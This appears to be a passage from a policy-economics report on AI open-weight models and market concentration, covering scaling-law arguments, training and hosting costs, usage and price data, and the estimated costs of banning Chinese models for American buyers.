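The best-known statement of this position came from a dispute in August 2026. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said on the *All-In* podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Anthropic's Dario Amodei say the company might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Baker accepted the correction but kept his broader criticism. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, he saw only two ways to handle a dangerous AI. One was to leave it to a few companies and politicians because it is too dangerous to spread, and the other was to spread it as widely as possible because it is too dangerous to concentrate. He preferred the second because betting on a benevolent absolute power has seldom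 ended well.

According to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*, Sholto Douglas, who works on Anthropic's computing infrastructure, replied that even fully open models do not solve inequality while a few well-funded laboratories hold the compute. Amodei developed the point on 15 August, calling Baker's alternatives a "false choice". He wrote that AI tends to concentrate power because of the scaling laws, the regular way models improve when developers train them with more compute. He thought open weights helped somewhat but mostly moved power to whoever had the most chips, roughly the leading laboratories and perhaps the companies that supply the hardware.

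Amodei also argued that fair institutions can spread power. He compared them with courts, which may feel stuffy but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice. In his view, rules could restrain the leading companies and still leave room for open weights. He cited tests that are stricter for the strongest models than for those catching up, and California's SB 53, which he said completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He overstated the exemption. Smaller frontier developers must still publish reports, though the heavier duties apply only to the largest.

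Amodei's comparison with courts is the weakest part of his argument. A court hears both sides and gives reasons, but the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 in June with a letter that, according to Anthropic, contained no specifics. Amodei described institutions at their best, while Baker worried about what officials actually do with such power.

Sacks replied in nine posts. He accused Anthropic of regulatory capture as the economist George Stigler described it, in which an industry obtains regulation and runs it mainly for its own benefit. He said a federal testing agency would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers, and would create queues that Chinese developers would not face. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

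Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compared AI with the printing press and the internet, which strengthened human intelligence by widening access to knowledge. He said society needs AI systems with different values for the same reason it needs varied media. By November his criticism was harsher. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* quotes him accusing Amodei of exaggerating dangers since 2019 "so that open models would be made illegal", and likening him to Ottoman rulers who restricted printing in Arabic script. The accusation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in July that a ban would be useless.

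Neither Sacks nor LeCun answered the point about chips, but LeCun's comparison with printing suggests a possible answer. Printing made books cheap to copy, though not to write. Model weights are also cheap to copy, so the effect of releasing them depends largely on how useful a copy is to someone without a data centre.

### What the scaling laws imply

Amodei helped to discover the laws he cites. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's error in predicting the next word-fragment falls steadily as training compute rises:

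error ∝ C^(−0.05)

C is the compute, and the formula assumes that the developer enlarges the model and its training data along with it. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. Even a cut of this size can matter, because models have gained many abilities as their prediction error fell. A company that spends ten times as much on compute as its competitors can therefore expect a better model if they all use the same methods.

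By the same formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute ends up with an error only about 12 per cent higher. Improving methods also help companies that are behind. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range from 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, a model that costs $80 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years. The leaders also advance in the meantime, so having more compute helps them stay ahead much more than it stops others from reaching a given level of ability.

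Forecasts that rising costs would leave open models behind have so far been wrong. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested that cost and secrecy might lengthen the delay before open models caught up with closed ones. AISI instead saw the delay shrink on cyber tasks between 2025 and July 2026. Results vary by test. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, from the technology analyst firm RedMonk, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 level with Opus 4.8 on one general index but tenth on a set of practical tasks.

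Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* objects that scaling laws broadly hold but are "no longer the whole story". Chinese developers have caught up using fewer chips, and American officials attribute part of this to distillation. If the officials are right, the strongest open models still depend on the leaders' compute, because they learned from models trained with it. RedMonk calls the distillation accusations unsubstantiated.

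### What it costs to train, adapt and run a model

Training a large AI model from scratch costs far more in computing power than adapting an open one. Training a model at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million hours on a data-centre chip. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, that comes to about $83 million, before staff, data and failed experiments. In *QLoRA* (2023), Tim Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion weights in 24 hours on one professional graphics chip, which would cost $72 at the same hourly rate.

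Running a model falls in between. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so one copy needs at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece.

| Activity | Chips and time | Cost at $3 per chip-hour | Rules that would raise the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model at 10²⁶ operations | 10,000 chips for 116 days | $83 million | Chip controls, audits, licences for frontier developers |
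| Fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights | 1 chip for a day | $72 | Bans on publishing weights, charters for AI companies of any size |
| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | 8 chips for a year | $210,000 | Bans on publishing or using weights, chip controls |
| Serve a mass market | 100,000 chips for a year | $2.6 billion | Chip controls |

Although a ban on publishing weights would not change what a frontier developer pays for training, it would greatly affect a company whose business is adapting models. The company would have to buy fine-tuning from a closed developer, on that developer's terms, or train a model from scratch for a million times the price. Weights are, in effect, stored compute. When Moonshot publishes K3, it gives away the result of a training run that almost none of its users could afford. Amodei is right that users still need chips, but a hospital or a university can rent eight.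 His argument is much stronger for a company that hopes to serve hundreds of millions of people.

Disclosure and audit duties add only a little to the cost of training. The FRONTIER Act would require audits only of developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would add 3 per cent to a $1 billion bill. A charter requirement that covered small companies could add far more proportionally, because legal fees could exceed a small company's entire spending on compute to adapt a model.

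Amodei's own account of what drives concentration implies that chip controls also concentrate AI. He argued in his July statement (reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights*, 2026) that China can't build stronger models than America's without American chips because of the scaling laws. But Chinese companies also publish most of the strongest open models, so controls that slow them also slow the supply of open weights. Amodei wants the controls for national security and doesn't claim that they spread power.

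### How large companies gain from openness

Critics of the technology industry reached a similar view of compute before Amodei's post. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accepted that open AI can let people inspect, reuse and extend a system. But they argued that large companies' power rests on things a download does not include, such as data, the labour that prepares it, computing power and access to customers, and that these would stay in the same hands even if a model were fully open.

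Widder, Whittaker and West also described how large companies profit from openness. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, two free toolkits that programmers use to build AI systems. Outsiders who build with a company's toolkit produce work that the company can easily use, and new employees arrive already trained in it. Cloud companies earn money when customers rent servers to run free models. Companies can also cite openness when they ask lawmakers for lighter regulation. The three did not want models closed, but they thought openness would do little for competition unless governments also acted on the underlying concentration, for example through antitrust law.

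Nvidia's conduct in 2026 fits this account well. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) points out that every downloaded model runs on accelerator chips, and that Nvidia has committed $26 billion to building open models. Nvidia can gain from this without its customers losing. A chip seller does better with thousands of AI developers than with five, so it has good reason to spread models widely, but no such reason to spread chipmaking.

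David Atkinson applied the argument to law. He teaches at the University of Texas and was previously a lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), he claims that open generative AI helps people infringe copyright and harms the environment without weakening the existing oligopoly. He wants open developers to meet the same legal standards as everyone else, with a narrow exception for research. To qualify, an institution would have to be a non-profit whose main purpose is science, forbid commercial use, require users to share their own versions on the same terms, and admit only verified researchers.

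Almost every open-weight model that matters to competition would fail that test, including Llama, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Atkinson could answer that these models hardly affect competition, but that was easier to argue in 2025, before the gap between open models and the best closed ones narrowed to months. His argument against special treatment under copyright law does not depend on how much they affect competition, since a model that increases competition can still infringe copyright.

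Having a choice of suppliers does not make users independent. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay of Stanford calls releasing weights without training data "open distribution". He says that if the strongest downloadable models come from a few Chinese laboratories, the result is the "same concentration of power, different flag". CFG, a European policy group, warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models replaces one dependency with another.

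Yet open weights do let governments start without a frontier lab's budget. An index of sovereign AI (national AI projects outside the United States and China) includes 40 language-model projects that disclose how they were built. According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 19 of them build on an open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both. A government that builds on Alibaba's Qwen can keep its copy permanently, but it still relies on Alibaba for a better model.

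### Companies that close their models by choice

Some of the decline in openness has happened without any law requiring it. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on the day it announced them, but never released those of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. In the spring of 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, saying that security concerns made it unsuitable for open release. Meta later promised to open it but had not done so by early September, according to RedMonk. In August it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, with weights "coming soon", and then announced a newer version before those weights appeared. Zuckerberg meanwhile warned in the press that restrictions on open models would concentrate power.

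Whether a company publishes its model's weights depends largely on money. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said of open models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A company can afford to publish weights if they help it sell other products, such as chips, cloud services or advertising, or if investors or a government cover the loss. RedMonk notes that China's $8 billion national AI fund helps to subsidise several developers. If a developer's subsidy or strategy changes, its next model may stay closed.

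Chinese developers have also tightened some terms. Alderson notes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Alibaba has released some models only, or first, through its own service. Alderson fears that most of the best open models could disappear within a year, leaving a handful of laboratories. But the trend is uneven. DeepSeek's licence became more permissive, and Alibaba later published a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence while restricting commercial use of the full model. Of the 96 models RedMonk tracks, 51 per cent are still open in some form.

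The largest threat to this supply now comes from Beijing. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) describes a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. Developers would need a licence to export a frontier model if it had at least two trillion weights, used 10²⁶ operations in training or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard (Colville, *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*). Kimi K3 and the full Qwen3.8-Max exceed the size threshold. The draft would also ban the export of some models with strong hacking abilities.

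The rules may be mild for open models. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that open-source exports could receive automatic licences. Colville thinks the central question is whether these licences will be mere paperwork or a new means of control. The ministries required companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies before the rules were final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this and suggests that officials are gathering information before they decide what to license.

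A strict Chinese licensing rule for open weights would count against the claim that compute alone determines how concentrated AI becomes, because a government would be closing models that companies had managed to train despite chip shortages. But Washington could neither cause nor prevent such a rule. Even if American law placed no restrictions on open weights, American users would not get the next Kimi model if Beijing refused to license its release.

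### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Concentration can also extend to the platforms that distribute models. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models for 18 million registered developers. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). A year earlier Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had turned down $500 million from Nvidia, and he has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". This time he approached Nvidia himself. He wanted more resources, scale and visibility, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. These ordinary commercial reasons support the view that the cost of operating at scale pulls even advocates of openness towards the largest companies.

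Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would accept models from every developer and support competitors' chips under Nvidia's ownership. Nvidia could keep that promise and still make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware, a concern reported in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Huang has since left the company, the subject of a CNAS commentary, so later managers will also have to keep his promise. The Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

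Nvidia's power over distribution would be limited because anyone with a copy of an openly licensed model can usually post it elsewhere. Developers would still lose something by moving, since their documentation, software tools and users are all in one place. An antitrust condition requiring equal treatment of competing chips would address this problem directly, unlike a rule about releasing weights.

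### How much concentration would remain

AI in the United States is concentrated even though no American law in force in 2026 forbids developers to publish weights. The strongest American models are all closed, and Nvidia sells more than half of the graphics chips that run AI data centres. Repealing the disclosure laws would save frontier developers a few per cent of their costs at most, and it would not give anyone else the money to train a frontier model. Fear of future rules may have encouraged some companies to keep their models closed, but commercial reasons alone seem enough to explain that choice.

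Even if governments dropped every restriction on releasing weights, almost all of the concentration among companies that train the strongest models would therefore remain, as would the concentration in chips. However, thousands of companies adapt and host models because they did not have to pay for training, and a ban on publishing weights would gradually remove the models they depend on. Compute explains why so few companies can build a model like K3, but it gives no reason to expect that the companies adapting and hosting such models would do as well without them.

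## Whether open-weight models hold down prices and market shares

Companies that adapt and host open-weight models restrain closed developers only if customers use the open models or could credibly switch to them. Americans used open models heavily in 2026 by some measures and very little by others. The prices of closed models fell over the same period, but the leading closed developers multiplied their revenue.

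### What two House committees found

On 20 November 2026, two House committees with Republican chairmen published the most detailed official account of why American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models. After a seven-month investigation, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China concluded that companies across the economy already use these models, that much of this use is hard to track, and that companies choose them for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The committees found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance. The chairmen want Americans to stop depending on Chinese models, so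 they had reason to stress how widely those models are used. Their finding that the United States lacks a competitive alternative deserves more weight, because it implies that removing the Chinese models would be expensive.

Some of the committees' numbers come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Uren (2026), in a column for the national-security publication Lawfare, reports that 60 per cent of the token requests Americans sent through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees also found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers used both as online services. They did not estimate what it costs a company to run an open model on its own machines.

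The price gap is much smaller among the strongest models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reported that Kimi K3 cost roughly 40 per cent less than leading closed models, and Moonshot later offered K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Token prices can also understate the cost of using a weaker model, which may need more tokens or attempts to finish the same job. In AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 cost a little over half as much per attempt as Anthropic's Opus models.

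The three companies that the committees examined use Chinese models for part of their work. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, sends the harder parts of its internal code review to an American frontier model and the routine parts to Kimi K2.6. According to OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*, DoorDash said this arrangement performed better and cost less than its previous one. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". But *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Airbnb also told CNBC that it relies mainly on American models and makes only limited use of Chinese ones.

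Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, went furthest by building its own coding model, Composer 2, on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. SpaceX bought Anysphere in August, and Cursor has since told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk" (Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*). SpaceX develops the closed Grok models, so Cursor may also have commercial reasons to switch.

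Choices like DoorDash's division of work could limit what closed developers charge for routine requests. In their letter to DoorDash, the committees listed "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers" among companies' reasons for choosing open weights. But the committees selected companies already known to use Chinese models, so the three cases do not show how common the practice is. A company's choice of a cheaper model also does not show that any closed developer lowered its prices in response.

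### Why OpenRouter is not the whole market

OpenRouter's customers are more likely than most buyers to pick a cheap model, because developers sign up to compare models and switch between them. A bank that uses Claude for everything will usually buy it from Anthropic or a cloud company, so its usage won't appear in OpenRouter's figures. Use of ChatGPT through its website or app doesn't appear there either.

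OpenRouter's data also leaves out companies that download weights and run the models themselves. Their bills for chips or rented servers don't show which models they ran. A product built on an adapted open model can also carry a new name, as Composer 2 does. The committees therefore warned that data from services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

These omissions have opposite effects, and both could be large. If OpenRouter handled 5 per cent of the tokens that Americans buy, and open models made up 60 per cent of tokens there and 15 per cent elsewhere, they would make up about 17 per cent of all purchased tokens. If companies also processed 25 tokens on their own open models for every 100 that Americans bought, the open share of the combined total would be about 34 per cent. Nobody appears to have measured either quantity for the whole country.

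Other counts cover different buyers. Ramp, which manages spending for businesses, tracks the AI services its customers pay for, and Fortune (2026) published Ramp's July figures. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Vercel, a platform for software developers, counts both the text that passes through it and the money spent. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports a tracker's count of OpenRouter tokens and an app-download study by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

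| What the figure counts | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American token requests on OpenRouter | August 2026 | 60% to open-weight models | Uren |
| All tokens on OpenRouter | Latest week as of 3 December 2026 | 73% to Chinese developers, 19% to American ones | UA.News |
| Text processed through Vercel | August 2026 | More than half by open models, up from 13% in April | Yeni Şafak |
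| Spending through Vercel | August 2026 | Nearly two-thirds to Anthropic | Yeni Şafak |
| Ramp customers that buy AI | July 2026 | 6.1% pay a service that hosts open models, up from 4.5% in January | Fortune |
| AI app downloads | Third quarter of 2026 | 81% for American models | UA.News |

Open models have a large share of the tokens processed but a small share of customers and spending. Software agents that work for hours use many tokens, and developers have good reason to give that work to cheap models. Market concentration, however, depends on sales. If Anthropic took 65 per cent of the spending on Vercel, its share alone would add 65² = 4,225 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, more than twice the level at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. Sales on Vercel were therefore very concentrated in the same month that open models processed most of the tokens.

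### Savings that buyers did not take

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue examined buyers' reluctance to use open models. They combined price and usage data from OpenRouter with the models' scores on standard tests. Open models typically scored about 90 per cent as high as closed ones. The closed models cost about six times as much on average, yet handled about 80 per cent of the tokens.

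Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and measured quality. They estimated that moving demand from those closed models to the better open ones would cut average prices by more than 70 per cent, or about $24.8 billion when scaled up to the whole market. The potential saving is large, but it is weak evidence that open models were already restraining prices. If customers pay six times as much for a slightly better model, then quality that tests miss, or the cost of switching, must matter a great deal to them. Test scores don't measure reliability, technical support or whether a lawyer will approve a supplier, so some of the apparent savings were probably never available.

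Buyers on OpenRouter have since become much more willing to switch. According to Cheng, Chinese models overtook American ones there in weekly tokens in February 2026 and had more than four times their volume by July. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also found companies moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 came out. The $24.8 billion estimate is therefore out of date for what remains unused, but the frictions behind it still help to explain why spending has shifted more slowly than token use.

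### Four months behind

How much customers will pay for a closed model depends partly on how long it stays better than any open one. In late 2025, the research institute Epoch AI put the average gap across many tests at around three months. By late October 2026, Yeni Şafak had attributed an estimate of about four months to Epoch. AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

If open models take four months to catch up with closed ones, a closed developer can still earn much of its revenue before they do. Anthropic told investors that more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. With that lag, open competition would mainly limit the price of older closed models, which most customers have already left. The 80 per cent figure does not prove that customers leave older models because of open ones, since Anthropic also encourages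 them to move to each new version.

An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that products built on a model that is neither the best nor the cheapest will not survive 2027. If that also applies to the developers of such models, open-weight models could drive out weaker closed competitors while the leaders keep their most profitable customers. Prices would fall, but sales might become more concentrated.

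### Price cuts after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025 at $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a comparable model. Eleven days later OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40, 63 per cent below the price of its previous small reasoning model. OpenAI had already announced o3-mini in December and left o1's price unchanged, so the lower price may not have been a response to R1, despite the timing. In February OpenAI priced GPT-4.5 at $150, while Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $15, the same price as earlier Sonnet models. In June OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80 per cent, from $40 to $8, and attributed the cut to more efficient software for running the model. By then Google was selling a closed rival, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for $10.

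Prices were also falling quickly before open models came close to the best closed ones. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $5 for the better GPT-4o in May 2024, two months before Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model. Competition from Google and Anthropic, together with lower costs, must explain most of that fall.

The clearest early case of an open model forcing down prices comes from China. Within about two weeks of DeepSeek releasing its cheap open-weight V2 in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its closed models by 97 per cent and Baidu made two of its models free. ByteDance also launched a very cheap closed model in that period, so even in this case DeepSeek was not the only source of pressure on prices. Chinese customers could also choose among many models of similar quality, so a low price for one model could more easily bring down the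 others.

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut that month, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September. The timing is consistent with these cuts being a response to K3, but the closed developers were also competing hard with one another. According to Yeni Şafak, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead among paid models for long.

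Average prices have fallen for several reasons. The financial research company Morningstar found that the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, a 34-fold drop. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. That would account for roughly a sevenfold drop over those 22 months if the cost of running models fell as fast as the cost of training them. The remaining fivefold drop would have to come from better chips, thinner profit margins and customers moving to cheaper models.

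Customers switching to cheaper models can lower the average price even if no company changes its own prices. OpenRouter reported that paid tokens on its platform rose 44-fold between January and November 2026 while spending rose 7.6-fold, so the average price fell by 83 per cent. Suppose every customer used a $5 model in January, and by November 88 per cent of the tokens went to a 30-cent open model. The average price would fall to 86 cents, also a drop of 83 per cent, but only the customers who switched would have gained from open models, because the $5 model would still cost $5.

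A better test would compare price cuts across kinds of work. If open models hold down prices, closed developers should cut prices most for routine work, which open models do well, and least for the hardest tasks. Anthropic's 20 per cent cut to the price of Opus, one of its strongest models, fits that pattern because it is much smaller than the fall in average prices. Nobody appears to have made this comparison systematically for 2026.

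### Growth at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues grew rapidly while anyone could download DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) adds that the number of customers who brought in at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900. Customers who were already buying a year earlier increased their total spending about ninefold.

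Higher revenue does not prove that closed developers kept their prices up, because customers may have bought far more at lower prices. A company that sells 40 times as many tokens at a fifth of the price earns eight times as much revenue. Revenue growth is stronger evidence about market shares, since cheap open models did not stop the leaders from collecting most of the new spending.

Anthropic's costs suggest that competition from open-weight models has not pushed its prices close to the cost of running its own models. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 201 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 per cent a year later. Part of this fall came from spreading the cost of training over many more sales. But if customers had forced Anthropic to match the prices of open-weight models, its margin would probably not have improved this much.

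Anthropic's revenue growth slowed after K3's launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent from the second quarter, compared with 145 per cent growth the quarter before. Revenue still rose by more than $5 billion, and growth rates tend to fall as companies get larger. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. However, Anthropic warned investors that the differences among advanced models might narrow, so its management takes that possibility seriously.

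### Whether free models weaken investment in better ones

Some opponents of open weights agree that they lower prices and object to them for that reason. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who now works for OpenAI, argued after K3's launch that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. He predicted that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. OpenAI would gain from weaker open-weight competition, but that has no bearing on whether Ball's argument is correct.

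A developer will build a new model only if it expects to recover the cost. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to research and train and brings in $1 billion a month until a free model matches it. With a lead of a year, the developer takes in $12 billion that year. With a lead of four months, it takes in $4 billion before the free model catches up. If customers then pay $100 million a month for the rest of the year, the developer loses $200 million. If they pay $400 million a month, it makes a profit of $2.2 billion. Ball's case is therefore strongest if customers stop paying for a closed model soon after an open one catches up.

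Kristian Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a post on the competition-law blog Truth on the Market, replied that a commodity is not communism, since private companies already supply open-source software that anyone can use. Linux copied many functions of Windows and macOS and then became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing, while companies made money from services and applications built around it. Stout argued that free substitutes pose little threat if customers keep paying for frontier abilities, and that if customers stop paying, they have decided those abilities aren't worth the premium. In his view, Ball cannot claim both that the frontier is very valuable and that open weights will end the investment needed to reach it.

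Those two claims can both be true. A new model may be worth a great deal to its users while its developer collects only four months of that value, just as a drug can be valuable even if no company would pay to develop it without a patent. The Linux comparison also fits some developers better than others. Google can lose money on models and earn it back from advertising or cloud services, but Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI. If open weights made selling models unprofitable, the developers most likely to survive would be those that belong to the largest technology companies.

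Investment has kept growing. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to chips and servers since late 2025, equal to nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate it earned in the first half of 2026. But investors have become less confident, and Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in October. Open models are only one possible reason for the decline.

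*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues, showed that British companies patented more as competition increased, up to a point, after which they patented less. Companies with close rivals had a strong reason to innovate to pull ahead, while companies far behind had less reason to try. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close rivals, which suggests that an open model a few months behind may still spur them to spend more. That would change if the open model could match each of their new models within weeks.

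Distillation strengthens Ball's argument, because a developer that learns from a rival's outputs avoids part of the cost of research. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. If he is right, less investment by closed developers would eventually slow the open ones too. Stout replied that the closed developers are best placed to spot fraudulent accounts and suspicious patterns of use. He argued that a ban on open models would shield them from the results of their poor security and weaken their incentive to improve it.

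Stout thought Ball's case would be more plausible as a trade complaint that China was selling below cost to damage an American industry. He doubted even that, since a company that gives its models away has no obvious way to raise prices later and recover its losses. American courts require a prospect of recovering losses in predatory-pricing cases, but American anti-dumping law does not. The House committees also describe how Chinese developers might recover losses, finding that they have begun to make money from their models, with new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The developers could also charge for later versions.

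### What removing Chinese open models would cost American buyers

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but they did not propose a general ban. The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models without restricting it, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. A full ban would face a legal obstacle because, as Stout points out, the main emergency-powers statute exempts informational materials.

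The cost of an effective ban can still be estimated roughly. Let s be the share of American buyers' AI spending that goes to Chinese open models, including the cost of hosting them. Let r be the price of the replacement divided by the price of the Chinese model, and let p be the rise in the price of closed models. If buyers keep doing the same amount of work, their total bill rises by:

s(r − 1) + (1 − s)p

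| Assumption | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on Chinese open models (s) | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Replacement price relative to the Chinese model (r) | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Rise in closed-model prices (p) | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Rise in the total bill | 1.5% | about 15% | about 63% |

Chinese models' share of spending is much lower than their share of tokens because they are cheap. If they handled half the tokens at a tenth of the price of other models, they would receive about 9 per cent of the money, and their share is probably smaller outside services like OpenRouter. The low replacement price assumes that American open models would replace most of the Chinese ones. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have published such models, and Amazon recently released its first, though Uren judges them inferior to Chinese ones. The high replacement price assumes that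 many buyers would need closed models instead. It is well below the maximum price gap of 30 times because buyers would look for the cheapest model that could do the job.

A 25 per cent rise in closed-model prices would reverse all of Anthropic's September cut to Opus prices, and open competition alone probably did not cause all of that cut. Reversing OpenAI's fivefold cut would raise prices far more, but would require OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop undercutting one another. The most likely result is a rise of about 2 to 15 per cent in the first year, between the low and middle cases. This estimate assumes a ban on using both existing and new weights. If Congress barred only new releases, the first-year effect would be close to zero.

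Companies that rely on Chinese models would face a much larger cost than the average. Under the middle assumptions, a company that spends 40 per cent of its AI budget on them would pay 83 per cent more for the same work. Many such companies would cut back instead and lose some of the benefit. A company like Anysphere would also have to rebuild its product on another model. The table omits these costs, and any gain from greater investment in frontier models if Ball is right.

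Banning Chinese open-weight models could make the American market measurably more concentrated even if their suppliers have few sales. Suppose three closed developers have 50, 25 and 15 per cent of American sales, while five Chinese and five American open-weight suppliers have 1 per cent each. If a ban moved the Chinese suppliers' sales to the three leaders in proportion to their size, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise from 3,360 to about 3,740. That increase of roughly 380 points is well above the 100 that the merger guidelines treat as significant.

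The committees also recommended a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training. If those models matched the Chinese ones on price and quality, the replacement price in the middle case would fall to 1, and buyers' bills would rise by about 5 per cent instead of 15. The rise would probably be even smaller, because closed developers would again face cheap open competitors and have less room to raise prices.

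## What licensing and safety rules did to competition in other industries

No government has restricted the release of open-weight models for long enough to show what happens to competition. Other industries have decades of experience with licences, safety tests and compliance duties, and the effects on competition have varied widely. The US airline industry went forty years without a new long-distance competitor while a federal board decided which airlines could fly. After Congress took that power away in 1978, new airlines entered, even though the same safety rules still applied.

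### Capture theory and how to test a claim of capture

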